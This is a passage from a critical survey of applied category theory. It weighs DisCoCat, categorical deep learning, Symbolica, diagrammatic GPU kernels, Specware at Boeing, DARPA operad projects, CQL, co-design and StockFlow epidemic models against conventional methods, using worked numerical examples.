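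Bob Coecke, Mehrnoosh Sadrzadeh and Stephen Clark proposed a solution called DisCoCat, short for "distributional compositional categorical". It is a functor from grammar to vector spaces. A noun becomes a vector. A transitive verb needs a noun on each side to make a sentence, so it becomes an array with one axis for the subject, one for the object and one for the resulting sentence. In the simplest case, the meaning of a sentence is a single number for how true it is. Let "dogs" be (1, 0) and "cats" be (0, 1), and let "chase" be this table:

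| | object: dogs | object: cats |
|---|---|---|
| subject: dogs | 0 | 0.9 |
| subject: cats | 0.2 | 0 |

Multiplying the table by the two nouns gives 0.9 for "dogs chase cats" and 0.2 for "cats chase dogs". Other nouns are mixtures of these two, so multiplying the table by them gives a mixture of its entries.

Edward Grefenstette and Sadrzadeh tested the idea in 2011 on 200 pairs of short sentences with ambiguous verbs. In "the table showed the result", for example, "showed" is closer in meaning to "expressed" than to "pictured". The categorical model's similarity scores correlated at 0.21 with people's ratings, compared with 0.17 for multiplying the word vectors and 0.05 for adding them. Different people's ratings correlated at 0.62 with each other. The theory had correctly predicted that verbs should act on nouns, but linguists who didn't use category theory had predicted this too. In 2010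 Marco Baroni and Roberto Zamparelli had represented adjectives as matrices that act on noun vectors, drawing on an older tradition in formal semantics.

The arrays also grow quickly. With 300 numbers for each noun and each sentence, a transitive verb needs 300³, or 27 million, numbers, and a verb like "give", which takes a third noun, needs 8.1 billion. Coecke and others hoped that quantum computers would help, because describing the state of 25 qubits takes more than 27 million numbers. In 2021 the company Cambridge Quantum, now part of Quantinuum, released lambeq, an open-source toolkit that parses a sentence, draws it as a string diagram and converts the diagram into a quantum circuit. Training adjusts the angles of the circuit's gates. Other research groups have used lambeq in experiments, so it counts as a working tool, though mainly for research on the method itself.

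The same year, Robin Lorenz and colleagues ran two such models on a small IBM quantum computer. The first sorted sentences by whether they were about food or computing. The dataset had 130 sentences with a vocabulary of 17 words. The model sorted 25 of the 30 test sentences correctly, or 83 per cent. A program that looked for words such as "sauce" and "software" would have sorted all 30 correctly. The second task used 105 phrases such as "device that detects planets", and the model had to decide whether the first noun was the subject or the object of the verb. It was right on 21 of 31 test phrases, or 68 per cent, compared with about half for guessing.

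These experiments showed that the circuits run and can learn something, which was their main purpose. Even then, they were far behind ordinary methods at language processing. In 2018 Google's BERT, a neural network with no built-in grammar, correctly labelled 94.9 per cent of 1,821 sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Large language models, which also learn from text without built-in grammar, now translate, write software and answer questions about whole books. Quantinuum has since extended its circuits from sentences to short stories. In 2024 its researchers trained a model on small stories in simulation and tested it on larger ones, partly on a quantum computer. This was a fair test of compositionality, but the stories were artificial and used a tiny vocabulary.

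### Backpropagation and network architectures

The networks that overtook DisCoCat learn by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to find how each weight should change. In 2017 Brendan Fong, David Spivak and Rémy Tuyéras showed that this procedure is a functor. It assigns each layer a "learner", which computes an output, adjusts its weights and sends a correction to the layer before it.

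Suppose two layers multiply their input by weights of 2 and 3. An input of 1 becomes 2 and then 6. If the correct answer is 5 and the error is half the squared difference, the slope of the error with respect to the output is 1. The slope for the second weight is 1 × 2 = 2, and the second layer passes 1 × 3 = 3 back to the first. The slope for the first weight is then 3 × 1 = 3. Differentiating the formula for the whole network gives the same two slopes. The layers can be handled separately because of the chain rule of calculus, which programmers had used to train networks since the 1980s.

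Later researchers described the same process with lenses, in which `get` computes the output and `put` carries the correction back. A reader of Baez's *Category Theorists in AI* (2025) mentions catgrad, a library built on this idea and now used by a start-up. Lenses may make for a tidy implementation, but ordinary libraries already calculate the same gradients.

Researchers at Symbolica, Google DeepMind and two British universities made a more ambitious claim in *Position* (Gavranović, Lessard and colleagues, 2024). They wanted a single theory to link the constraints a network should satisfy with the code that implements it. Geometric deep learning already does this for symmetries. For example, if shifting an image should simply shift the output, the layer has to be a convolution, the standard operation in image recognition. But geometric deep learning doesn't cover the many computations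 that, unlike symmetries, can't be reversed.

Their theory therefore starts from data types. To process a list, a program needs a starting state and a rule that combines the current state with the next item. If the rule has learnable weights and the program uses the same weights at every step, the result is a recurrent neural network. Starting from trees gives recursive networks in the same way. The theory uses monads, one level more abstract than Haskell's, to derive the condition that the weights be the same at each step. Researchers had been building both kinds of network for decades, so these results restate known designs. The paper also argued that the theory could inform the design of new architectures, which would be a real test of the theory.

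A year later, one of the same researchers contributed to *Tensor Species*, a talk by Dudzik, Veličković and colleagues (2025). They repeated the belief that abstract mathematics can help to design networks, "even though history suggests otherwise". They also warned that ideas from ordinary programming can use a lot of memory in a network. A pair of items normally takes twice the memory of one, but the corresponding construction for a vector of 1,000 numbers can take a million numbers, the same growth that made DisCoCat's verbs so large. They added that nobody seems to have a good purely algebraic theory of attention, the central operation of large language models.

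In October 2025 a student, Pierre R (2025), asked a forum of category theorists for papers in which category theory was essential to a theoretical result in AI (*Papers Where CT Is Essential For Theoretical Results in AI?*). Nobody named one. One participant, James Deikun, guessed that there probably weren't any important results of this kind, because hardly any theory applies to the networks people use in practice. The thread was short, but its readers had good reason to offer an example.

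Sheaf theory, which overlaps with category theory but owes more to topology, offers a better case. Many networks for graphs repeatedly average each node with its neighbours, which works badly when linked nodes tend to be of different kinds. In 2022 Cristian Bodnar and colleagues proved that putting a suitable matrix on each edge lets such averaging separate kinds that it would otherwise blur together. Their network did well on several datasets of such graphs. The theorem explained why the matrices should help, and the experiments supported it, though an engineer could have thought of using them without the theory.

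### Symbolica

The 2024 position paper also attracted investors. Baez describes its effect on Symbolica, a company that George Morgan founded after leaving Tesla. Morgan began with $2 million from the investor Vinod Khosla and an approach that used hypergraphs, in which an edge can join more than two points. After the paper led the company to turn towards category theory, Khosla invested another $30 million and Morgan hired several category theorists.

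According to Baez, Morgan was never fully convinced and still wanted to pursue hypergraphs. The disagreement continued until Morgan fired some of the category theorists, one of whom was removed from the office on the spot. Another category theorist resigned. This is one person's account, and Baez has many friends among the category theorists working in AI. He writes that nondisclosure agreements keep those involved from discussing the matter publicly.

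Symbolica has since turned to Agentica, a framework for AI agents that work by writing and running code. The company released a version for programmers in December 2025 and one for the general public in March 2026. In *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026), it reported that a 350-line Python agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 85.28 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles.

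Its best-known result came on a harder test. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a collection of games without instructions or stated goals, which an agent must work out by exploring. Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports a score of 36.08 per cent on the public games, again with Opus 4.6, for $1,005. The same model without Agentica scored 0.25 per cent and cost $8,900. In lairv's forum thread *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, another user objected that the agent's prompts were specific to this benchmark.

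The lead had gone by November 2026, when ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Symbolica doesn't mention category theory in its announcements of Agentica and its scores. The software coordinates other companies' models, so its scores are no evidence for or against the theory that helped Symbolica raise money.

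### Diagrams for faster GPU code

Attention has no satisfying algebraic theory, but string diagrams have helped two researchers make it run fast. Graphics processors (GPUs), which run most neural networks, have a large, slow memory and many small, fast ones beside the processing units. Moving data between slow and fast memory often takes longer than the arithmetic. Attention compares every word in a text with every other, so 10,000 words produce 100 million scores. A simple program writes the scores to slow memory, reads them back to turn them into weights, writes the weights to slow memory, and reads those back to average the words' vectors.

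FlashAttention, which Tri Dao and colleagues released in 2022, does all this in fast memory. It can do so because computing a weighted average doesn't require the whole list at once. If the values 10 and 20 have weights 1 and 3, their average is (10 + 60)/4 = 17.5. A program can go through the list in chunks, keeping only running totals of the weighted values (10, then 70) and the weights (1, then 4), and divide at the end.

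Abbott and Zardini (2024) derived FlashAttention from diagrams in *FlashAttention on a Napkin*. Each wire stands for one axis of an array, and its colour shows which memory holds the data, so a reader can work out from the diagram how much data an algorithm moves and how much fast memory it needs. They also proved that an operation that can process its input in chunks can still do so when certain other operations are placed before it or when it is repeated along another axis. Applying this result, starting with the weighted average, gives FlashAttention in a few steps.

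The algorithm was already two years old, and Abbott and Zardini didn't write or time any code. They did offer an explanation of the algorithm's speed, which they left others to test. FlashAttention-3 reaches 75 per cent of a chip's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers but only 60 per cent with 8-bit numbers. Abbott and Zardini calculated that both figures would follow if the step that turns scores into weights took about 66 per cent longer than its ideal time. That step needs exponentials, which GPUs compute slowly.

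The next paper made something new. Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory*, proved that attention can still run in chunks if one replaces the usual weights with another kind of normalisation. They chose one without exponentials and called the result spherical attention. Its weights can be negative, which suits models of genes that switch each other on or off. They then used the diagrams to write code for an Nvidia A100 chip:

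| | Result for spherical attention |
|---|---|
| Speed on long inputs | about 200 trillion operations per second |
| Share of the chip's maximum | 64 per cent |
| Compared with PyTorch, a standard library | up to 3.6 times as fast |
| Compared with FlashAttention-2 | within 5 per cent, at a length of about 41,500 |

This is impressive for a small team, since experts had spent years tuning FlashAttention-2. But FlashAttention-2 has to compute exponentials and spherical attention doesn't, so one might have hoped that spherical attention would be clearly faster. The team also chose input lengths that divide evenly among the chip's 108 processing units. The results cover only speed on random numbers, so they don't show whether a network with spherical attention learns anything useful about genes.

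Of the theories in these four areas, this one comes closest to having led engineers to a new and useful design. Yet that design came mostly from the diagrams, and Abbott and Zardini wrote in 2024 that the underlying category theory was "not covered in this paper". *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms* (Abbott and Zardini, 2026), funded by DARPA, supplies that theory. Its central problem is how to record which axes an operation acts on and which it repeats along. For instance, if a program applies the weighting step of attention to a table, the table's shape doesn't show whether each row or each column should add up to 1. Two matching software packages, in Python and TypeScript, store this information, draw the diagrams and generate PyTorch code. Abbott and Zardini used them to describe all of DeepSeek-V3, a large language model. Generating fast GPU code automatically is still a goal.

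Engineers have also made progress without the diagrams. Two researchers at Nvidia published the running-total method for attention's usual weights in 2018, four years before FlashAttention. In 2024 PyTorch added FlexAttention, which lets a programmer describe a variation on attention in a few lines and compiles it into a single fast program. FlexAttention keeps the exponentials, so it wouldn't have produced spherical attention. But it already automates part of what Abbott and Zardini hope to automate, and it is a much tougher baseline than the version of PyTorch they beat by a factor of 3.6.

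## Case reports from industrial engineering

Researchers at Boeing applied category theory to an industrial design problem in the 1990s and produced a program that worked but apparently never went into production. Later projects have applied the theory to military planning, data integration and robot design. As is usual with case reports, almost all accounts of this work come from people who developed or promoted the methods.

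### Specware at Boeing

Boeing had put a lot of engineering knowledge into software, including programs that designed parts and planned factory schedules. When a requirement changed, programmers often couldn't tell which assumptions lay behind the code. *Systems Synthesis* (Williamson, 2001), Boeing's own account of the project, adds that the people who knew those assumptions were leaving. The median time American engineers had been with their current employer fell from 6.3 years in 1983 to 4.8 years in 2000.

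Michael Healy started the project around 1995. He and his colleague Keith Williamson wanted to store this knowledge as formal specifications and generate the programs from them. They used Specware, a tool from the Kestrel Institute, a Palo Alto research organisation. Two of its developers, Srinivas and McDonald (1996), describe Specware as a direct implementation of category theory and some related mathematics.

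A specification lists some types, some operations on them, and axioms that the operations must obey. An arrow between specifications translates the types and operations of one into those of the other, and every translated axiom must be provable there. A colimit glues several specifications together along the parts they share. Here is a simplified version of Williamson's example about aircraft parts:

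```
Shared:    type Thing
           volume : Thing -> Number

Physics:   type Object
           volume, density, mass : Object -> Number
           mass(x) = volume(x) * density(x)

Geometry:  type Box
           size, height, length, width : Box -> Number
           size(b) = height(b) * length(b) * width(b)
```

One arrow goes from Shared to Physics and sends `Thing` to `Object` and `volume` to `volume`. Another goes from Shared to Geometry and sends `Thing` to `Box` and `volume` to `size`. The colimit contains everything in the three specifications but merges whatever the arrows link. `Object` and `Box` become a single type, which we can call `Part`, and `volume` and `size` become a single operation. We can now prove that a part's mass is the product of its height, length, width and density, which doesn't follow from Physics or Geometry alone. An aluminium sheet measuring 2 metres by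 1 metre by 1 centimetre has a volume of 0.02 cubic metres, so at 2,800 kilograms per cubic metre its mass is 56 kilograms. Without the arrows, the colimit would keep objects and boxes separate, and nothing would connect size to mass.

Specware computes colimits automatically. According to Kestrel's own report, *Specware* (McDonald and Anton, 2001), this takes time essentially proportional to the size of the input. Turning a specification into code is much harder. The developer does this in steps called refinements, such as representing sets as bags (collections that may contain repeats) and bags as lists. Composing these two refinements represents sets as lists, and Specware can also combine refinements of a specification's parts into a refinement of the whole. But someone must prove that each refinement preserves the axioms, and the Boeing team often did this by hand.

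### The equipment locator

The team generated a small component for a mechanical design task in 1997, and management then asked for something bigger. They chose the problem of placing electrical equipment on an airliner's shelves. On 23 February 1999, Williamson demonstrated a fairly large program, generated from specifications, that found the layout with the least wiring while respecting limits on where each item could go. Healy announced the result the same day to a mailing list for category theorists, in *Industrial application* (1999).

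According to Healy, the engineers thought the program might be very useful, but he thought their interest in how Williamson had made it mattered more. They could change a requirement and replay the derivation instead of editing the code, and Specware would flag any step that no longer worked. The team, whose slogan was "Re-use specifications, not software", made such changes in 1999.

Healy also warned against overselling the work, which was applied research and "not yet in technology transfer". When the project began, most colleagues thought it was crazy to apply category theory to anything, and others expected applications to take 12 to 20 years. A year after the demonstration, Healy and Williamson (2000), in *Applying Category Theory to Derive Engineering Software from Encoded Knowledge*, called it a turning point for mathematically rigorous methods in industry, but added that the tool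 needed more development before it would be generally usable.

In 2001 Williamson still described transfer to industry as a future goal. It was unclear whether automatic theorem provers were good enough, whether the method would work for large applications, and how much money companies would save by reusing specifications, even though reuse was the main reason for using the method. The public record of the work at Boeing seems to end there, with no sign that aircraft designers adopted the equipment locator. The colleagues who predicted a wait of 12 to 20 years, which would have ended between 2007 and 2015, may have been too optimistic.

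Specware itself lasted longer. Motorola used it to specify part of a secure operating system kernel, but not to generate the code, and the work led to a product. Kestrel developed military schedulers that, by its own account, ran at least 25 times as fast as competing ones. McDonald and Anton attribute the speed mainly to a good choice of algorithm. A later overview by Kestrel's Smith still lists Specware among the institute's research systems.

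### A trial against a conventional team

The National Security Agency (NSA), an American intelligence agency, sponsored a direct comparison of Specware and a conventional process by asking two contractors to write software for a building's card-key entry system. A team at Motorola used Specware, and the other team used a conventional process that had earned the second-highest rating on a standard industry scale. The NSA deliberately left some ambiguities in the requirements, and the University of Maryland evaluated the results.

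The conventional team finished in two months and the Specware team in four. Boeing had also found that writing full formal specifications took about twice as long. The Specware program correctly admitted or refused people 77 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the conventional program according to Williamson, or 58 per cent according to McDonald and Anton. According to both reports, small corrections would have raised Specware's score to 98 per cent, while the conventional program had no comparably easy fix.

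The Specware software was supposed to be correct by construction, but it scored 77 per cent because the team had misread one of the ambiguous requirements. The proofs show only that the code matches the specification. The trial had one team per method, and the 98 per cent is a projection. The trial also tested formal specification as a whole, so the result can't show whether colimits helped. According to Williamson, the NSA study found the Specware approach much better but not mature enough for wide use.

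Other formal methods offered many of the same benefits. Williamson credits two of them, VDM and the B-Method, with meeting all of Boeing's goals except managing complexity and involving users. Both methods also refine specifications into code, but without category theory. Engineers used the B-Method to develop safety software for the driverless metro line that Paris opened in October 1998, four months before Williamson's demonstration.

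### CASCADE and the yacht-race problem

DARPA, which also funded the HACMS work on secure vehicles, launched its Complex Adaptive System Composition and Design Environment programme (CASCADE) in 2015. The programme dealt with systems made of other systems, such as a fleet of ships, aircraft and drones. DARPA (2015) said that existing tools made it impossible to design such systems systematically, and hoped to use sheaf theory and similar mathematics to combine different kinds of data and models.

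Metron, a contractor in Virginia, worked with John Baez on a version based on operads. An operad is like a category whose arrows, called operations, can have several inputs. Here, each operation is a way to assemble several components into one system, which can then be a component in a larger system. An algebra of the operad supplies the actual components and calculations, another case of functorial semantics. Baez and Foley, two of the method's developers, recall in *Operads for Designing Systems of Systems* (2020) that they had expected to use existing mathematics. But one of their first problems, which concerned aircraft that communicate directly with one another, required a new theory. In their solution, an operation specifies possible links between aircraft, and the algebra creates only the links between aircraft that are within range of each other.

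They then tackled search and rescue. Storms during the 1979 Fastnet yacht race and the 1998 Sydney to Hobart race killed 19 and 6 people and left damaged boats scattered over a huge area. The task was to choose ships, aircraft and drones within a budget, and to decide which should carry which, so that they could search such an area quickly. Foley, Breiner and colleagues (2021), in *Operads for complex system design specification, analysis and synthesis*, also written by developers, give example data. The sweep width is roughly the width of the strip that a searcher covers effectively, here when looking for a person in the water. Multiplying it by the search speed gives the area covered per hour, in square nautical miles:

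| | Price | Search speed | Sweep width | Area per hour | Area per hour for each $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutter (large ship) | $200 million | 11 knots | 0.5 miles | 5.5 | 0.03 |
| Helicopter | $9 million | 90 knots | 0.5 miles | 45 | 5 |
| Quadcopter | $15,000 | 35 knots | 0.5 miles | 17.5 | 1,170 |

Quadcopters are by far the best value, but they can fly for only four hours and in this model can't be based at a port, so something else must carry them to the scene. The best designs the team's algorithms found did this, delivering many cheap searchers quickly. One can nearly guess that answer from the table, so it isn't strong evidence for operads.

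The operad was meant to exclude impossible arrangements, such as a helicopter on a small boat. The user lists which types can carry which, and the software constructs the operad from the list. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that any other framework would need similar data. Some ordinary constraints were surprisingly hard to express. Baez's student Joe Moeller had to prove new theorems to build a limit on the number of quadcopters per helicopter into the operad itself, although the same limit is a single inequality in standard optimisation software.

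The team also used operads to plan missions, such as recovering pilots who had been shot down. They built plans from basic tasks that require several vehicles to meet, such as refuelling a helicopter in the air. A commercial optimiser, CPLEX, then searched for a good plan, but Baez and Foley report that it could handle only problems that are small by the standards of real applications. In 2021, Foley and colleagues described the method's technical maturity as "intermediate".

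### From CASCADE to the Marine Corps

CASCADE is complete, but some of its technology reached users through another DARPA programme, PROTEUS, which built a war game for the US Marine Corps. Metron (2021) says it adapted COMPOSER, its mathematical framework from CASCADE, to create two planning aids. One forecasts how much fuel, ammunition and other supplies a battle plan will need and plans their delivery. The other recommends which radios and jammers to put on which units and how to move them.

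Marines from an infantry battalion tried PROTEUS for five days in spring 2021. According to DARPA's *PROTEUS Transitions to Marine Corps Warfighting Lab* (2021), the software then moved to the Corps' experimental laboratory in Quantico, Virginia. C4ISRNET's *Marines adopt DARPA force design software to build the Corps* (2021) adds that Marine Corps leaders had already used it while working on a plan to reorganise the service, though the article relies heavily on DARPA's statement.

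PROTEUS therefore meets the test for a working tool, at least during the trial. Category theory's contribution lies in the two planning aids; other contractors built the simulated battlefield and the database of equipment. But neither DARPA nor Metron explains how much of the operad theory remained in the aids. Nobody published a comparison with Marines who planned without them, and there seems to be no public account of how the laboratory has used the software since 2021.

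### The NIST workshops

In March 2018 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held a workshop on turning applied category theory into concrete applications. *Workshop on Applied Category Theory* (Breiner, Pollard and Subrahmanian, 2020) divides the problem into community development, applications in particular fields, teaching, software tools, marketing and funding, and gives goals, obstacles and a prospective timeline for each. This list suggests that a lack of training, usable software and funding for both kept theory from practice more than a shortage of theorems did.

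The gap remained at a second workshop in November 2022, which aimed partly to start conversations about a consortium of companies, universities and research laboratories. *Workshop on Compositional Structures in Systems Engineering and Design* (Breiner, Moeller and colleagues, 2024) lists participants from Chevron, Lockheed Martin and NASA. NASA's Alan Hylton presented a way to use sheaves to find routes through a future solar system internet, in which links come and go as planets and spacecraft move. NIST is not a neutral observer, since Breiner and Subrahmanian also helped write the 2021 paper on operads with Metron.

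### Moving data with CQL

Ryan Wisnesky demonstrated software at the 2022 workshop. His company, Conexus, uses categorical methods to combine data from different sources, and its query language, CQL, is open source. A CQL schema describes a set of tables and the links between them. The user specifies how two schemas correspond, and CQL computes how to move the data between them.

A recent example comes from Nagy, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *A Categorical Approach to Semantic Interoperability Across Building Lifecycle*. Wisnesky is one of the co-authors, so this too is a developers' report. Architects often store designs in a format called IFC, while building operators may use one called BRICK. When a building opens, someone must match each sensor in the design to the right stream of readings. The paper does this for five rooms, each with an air conditioner and a temperature sensor.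 Two rows with made-up labels are enough to show how it works:

| Air conditioner | Room | Sensor's device ID |
|---|---|---|
| U1 | R240 | D17 |
| U2 | R260 | D18 |

The BRICK table starts out empty. The user declares that air conditioners in the design correspond to equipment in BRICK, and rooms to locations. A further rule equates each machine's location with the room it occupies in the design. The last rule says that if a sensor is attached to a machine, its device ID is also the ID of the machine's data stream. The BRICK schema requires every machine to have a data point, which the design doesn't include. CQL therefore creates P1 and P2 and uses the last rule to fill in their IDs:

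| Equipment | Location | Data point | Data stream ID |
|---|---|---|---|
| U1 | R240 | P1 | D17 |
| U2 | R260 | P2 | D18 |

As with Specware's colimits, the result contains only what the rules require, and two records merge only if the rules make them equal. CQL can choose row labels such as P1 freely, but it must preserve attributes such as D17. This distinction avoids the problem Wisnesky once had with Alice, Bob and Charlie. The rules also expose contradictions. If U1 had two sensors with different IDs, the last rule would imply that the IDs were equal, so the user would have to correct the rule or the data.

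Nagy and colleagues stress how few mappings the method needs. More than 40 data formats exist for buildings. Connecting every pair of 40 formats would take 780 mappings, but connecting them in a chain takes 39. They demonstrate the approach with IFC, BRICK and RealEstateCore, a format for property management. After they mapped IFC to each of the others, CQL could also link an electricity meter in BRICK to a lease in RealEstateCore, because both refer to the same room. Converting everything through one common format needs about as few mappings, but Nagy and colleagues argue that such conversions usually lose information and go in only one direction, while CQL constructs the combined schema itself and can send data back.

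The migration above didn't require category theory. The paper reproduces the result of an earlier study that had matched the IDs by hand. CQL's rules would work just as well for 500 rooms, but so would a short SQL query. Other systems derived data migrations from logical rules before CQL did. In the early 2000s, Ronald Fagin and colleagues at IBM and elsewhere developed a theory of data exchange that also covers creating missing records where the rules require them, and IBM built related technology into its products.

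Wisnesky's work with spreadsheets may make a better case for CQL. Breiner and colleagues describe how CQL merges different engineers' spreadsheets into one database while keeping the originals as views. If an engineer enters a value that breaks a colleague's constraint, the software flags it. Nagy and colleagues say this method has been useful in the oil and gas industry, but there seem to be no independent figures for customers or time saved. Cook, an outsider, called CQL promising in *Category theory for data science* in 2019 and liked the modest tone of its website, but hadn't examined it closely.

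### Co-design

Zardini, a co-author of the building paper, is better known in engineering for co-design, a method he developed with the roboticist Andrea Censi. It describes each component by what it provides and what it requires. Furter, Huang and Zardini (2026), in *Composable Uncertainty in Symmetric Monoidal Categories for Design Problems*, define a design problem as a relation Φ(f, r), which is true if the resources r are enough to provide the functionality f. More resources, or a less demanding task, can never make a true relation false. Two design problems compose by matching the resources of one with the functionality of the other:

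(Φ then Ψ)(f, q) is true if Φ(f, r) and Ψ(r, q) are both true for some r.

Design problems form a monoidal category in which wires can loop back, and most of the difficulty comes from these loops. For example, a drone needs a battery to fly, but the battery adds weight, so the drone needs a bigger battery. Suppose the drone and its cargo weigh 2 kilograms without the battery, and flying each kilogram for half an hour takes 75 watt-hours. These figures and the prices below are invented for simplicity.

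A premium battery stores 150 watt-hours per kilogram. Start with no battery. Lifting 2 kilograms takes 150 watt-hours, so the drone needs a 1-kilogram battery. The total is now 3 kilograms, which takes 225 watt-hours and a 1.5-kilogram battery. Repeating the calculation gives 1.75, then 1.875, and the numbers approach 2 kilograms, the lightest battery that works. A basic battery that stores 100 watt-hours per kilogram would have to be much heavier:

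| Battery | Price per kilogram | Battery mass | Total price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premium | $150 | 2 kg | $300 |
| Basic | $40 | 6 kg | $240 |

The method keeps both solutions because one is lighter and the other is cheaper. A one-hour flight would use 150 watt-hours per kilogram, so the premium battery would have to weigh as much as the whole drone, including itself. This is impossible, and each repetition of the calculation would add another 2 kilograms. The same procedure therefore finds the best trade-offs and shows when no design exists. This meets Zardini's condition that a categorical description should also help solve the problem.

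The guarantee comes from order theory, the mathematics of "better" and "worse", which Censi used when he introduced co-design in 2015. Category theory mainly organises how the pieces fit together. Aircraft designers have long estimated weights by repeating a calculation until the result settles, and co-design extends this method to many components and several competing goals.

Until recently, the method handled uncertainty only by calculating best and worst cases. If the drone's battery might store 100 to 150 watt-hours per kilogram, the method could give a range of 2 to 6 kilograms for the battery needed for a half-hour flight, but not the probability that 3 kilograms would be enough. Furter and colleagues add probabilities and prove that the resulting design problems still compose in the same ways. Published applications, such as a study of self-driving taxis in Washington, DC, seem to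 come mostly from Censi, Zardini and their collaborators. There is little public evidence so far that other engineers rely on the method.

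## Case reports from epidemic and climate modelling

StockFlow, the epidemic-modelling software that Baez helped to develop, joins small models into larger ones and splits a population into groups, as its developers promised. By March 2026 it had not spread among epidemiologists, and category theorists had made even less progress in climate science. They blame the effort of switching from models that already work. This explanation fits climate science better than epidemiology, where models are often small and researchers frequently start new ones.

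### Stocks, flows and equations

Jay Forrester introduced stock-and-flow diagrams in the 1950s as part of System Dynamics, a way of simulating companies and other complex systems. A stock is a quantity that can build up, such as the number of infected people, and a flow moves part of it from one stock to another. The simplest epidemic model has three stocks: susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). Suppose a town of 1,000 people has 10 infected and 990 susceptible. Each infected person has 0.4 contacts a day that would infect a susceptible person, and stays infectious for 10 days on average. With N for the total population, the flows are:

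| Flow | From | To | Rate per day | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | S | I | 0.4 × I × S/N | 3.96 |
| Recovery | I | R | I/10 | 1 |

Each stock changes by its inflows minus its outflows, so the number of infected people is growing by 2.96 a day. This rule turns the diagram into differential equations, which a computer can solve step by step.

StockFlow stores the diagram as linked tables that list the stocks, the flows and which stocks each rate depends on. In mathematical terms, a schema specifies the tables and a functor gives their contents. The operations on these tables come from Catlab, a general library for category theory in the programming language Julia. StockFlow and an older package, AlgebraicPetri, are both built on Catlab, so category theory is part of how they work. Both belong to a family of software called AlgebraicJulia.

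AlgebraicPetri uses Petri nets, which represent infection as a process that takes one susceptible and one infected person and returns two infected people. Baez recounts that the developers recreated part of the UK's main COVID-19 model with Petri nets before epidemiologists steered them towards stock-and-flow diagrams. These diagrams are more flexible because they allow any formula for a rate. In the usual reading of a Petri net, each rate is a constant multiplied by the inputs, which rules out dividing by a changing population.

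Baez, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Compositional Modeling with Stock and Flow Diagrams*, criticise existing stock-and-flow programs for two limitations. Modellers can combine models only by passing data files between them or building a third model by hand, and the programs treat every diagram as differential equations. The second limitation matters early in an outbreak. In the differential equations, with the rates above, a single infected person always starts an epidemic. If infections and recoveries happen at random, the outbreak has about a one in four chance of dying out by itself, because recovery is a quarter as fast as infection. Li, Patterson and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional System Dynamics*, report that their framework now lets modellers interpret the same diagram as either differential equations or a random process. Epidemiologists already had other software for random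 simulations, so the gain is that they don't have to write the model twice.

### Joining models along shared stocks

The 2025 paper also joins a vaccination model to the model above. Suppose the vaccination model has two stocks, S and V (vaccinated), and moves 1 per cent of susceptible people to V each day. The modeller declares that S is the same stock in both diagrams, and StockFlow merges the two copies. The town's susceptible population then falls by 3.96 + 9.9, or 13.86 people a day. Because the map from diagrams to equations is a functor, adding the two models' rates for S gives the same result as calculating the rate from the merged diagram.

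StockFlow calculates the total population N by adding up every stock linked to it, and S has a link to N in both diagrams. If the modeller merged S and N but not the link between them, the combined model would have two links from S to N and count the susceptible people twice. N would be 1,990, and the infection rate would drop from 3.96 to about 2 a day. Li and colleagues avoid this by including the link in the interface that the two models share. The merging is exact, but someone who knows the models must still decide what to merge.

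Baez and colleagues used the same method to build a COVID-19 model from three parts: one for infection and hospital care, one for vaccination, and one for people without symptoms. The result has nine stocks and nine equations, and is a simplified version of a model that Saskatchewan used for daily planning and the Public Health Agency of Canada used for weekly reports on all ten provinces. The simplified version leaves out deaths, testing and transmission by people without symptoms. It shows that StockFlow can reproduce the main structure of a model that governments relied on, although they didn't rely on the StockFlow version itself.

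### Splitting a model by age

Epidemiologists often need to divide a population into groups that behave differently. Libkind, Baas and colleagues automate this division in AlgebraicPetri (*An Algebraic Framework for Structured Epidemic Modeling*, 2022). They start with a model of five states: susceptible, vaccinated, infected without vaccination, infected despite vaccination, and recovered. A separate diagram has two states, child and adult, and specifies who can infect whom.

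To combine the diagrams, the software pairs every state in one with every state in the other. It pairs processes only if they have the same type. An infection is an interaction between two people, so it pairs with each kind of contact between the age groups. Recovery happens to one person, so it pairs once with children and once with adults. The construction is a pullback, a standard operation in category theory that Catlab provides. Applying the rule gives these counts:

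| | Disease model | Age diagram | Combined model |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Infections | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Recoveries and vaccination | 3 | 2 | 6 |

The modeller specifies seven entries instead of ten states, which saves little work. The saving grows when there are more groups, because the number of entries is a sum and the number of states is a product. Five disease states, ten age groups and ten regions require 25 entries (5 + 10 + 10) but produce 500 states (5 × 10 × 10).

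The age diagram has three kinds of contact because it lets children infect adults but doesn't let adults infect children. Adding that fourth kind would give 16 infections. The software accepts both versions because both are valid diagrams, and it can't determine which one describes the disease. It does reject some nonsensical diagrams. In a malaria model, for example, a modeller can use types to forbid a person from turning into a mosquito, or one mosquito from infecting another.

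Ordinary stock-and-flow programs also save modellers from typing out every state, because they allow subscripts, which let one infection formula apply to every age group. Li and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that a model with several subscripts is hard to read because one diagram mixes the disease, ageing and movement. With a pullback, each has its own diagram, which a modeller can replace without changing the others. The order of splitting also doesn't affect the result. These are real conveniences, but they should be compared with what subscripts offer rather than with typing 500 states by hand.

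### What nobody measured

Libkind and colleagues came closest to comparing their method with ordinary practice. In 2021, Daniel Citron and colleagues had combined three disease models with two models of how people travel, adjusting each combination by hand. AlgebraicPetri generated four of the six combinations automatically, and the equations were the same except that one version counted people and the other used proportions. This shows that the method works on a problem epidemiologists had chosen. But Libkind and colleagues didn't record how long either approach took, and neither StockFlow paper compares modelling time or error rates with those of ordinary software.

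A teacher could fairly easily test StockFlow by giving two groups of students the same epidemic model and asking them to add vaccination and three age groups. One group would use StockFlow and the other an established program such as Vensim. The time they took and the mistakes they made would be better evidence about StockFlow's value than another worked example.

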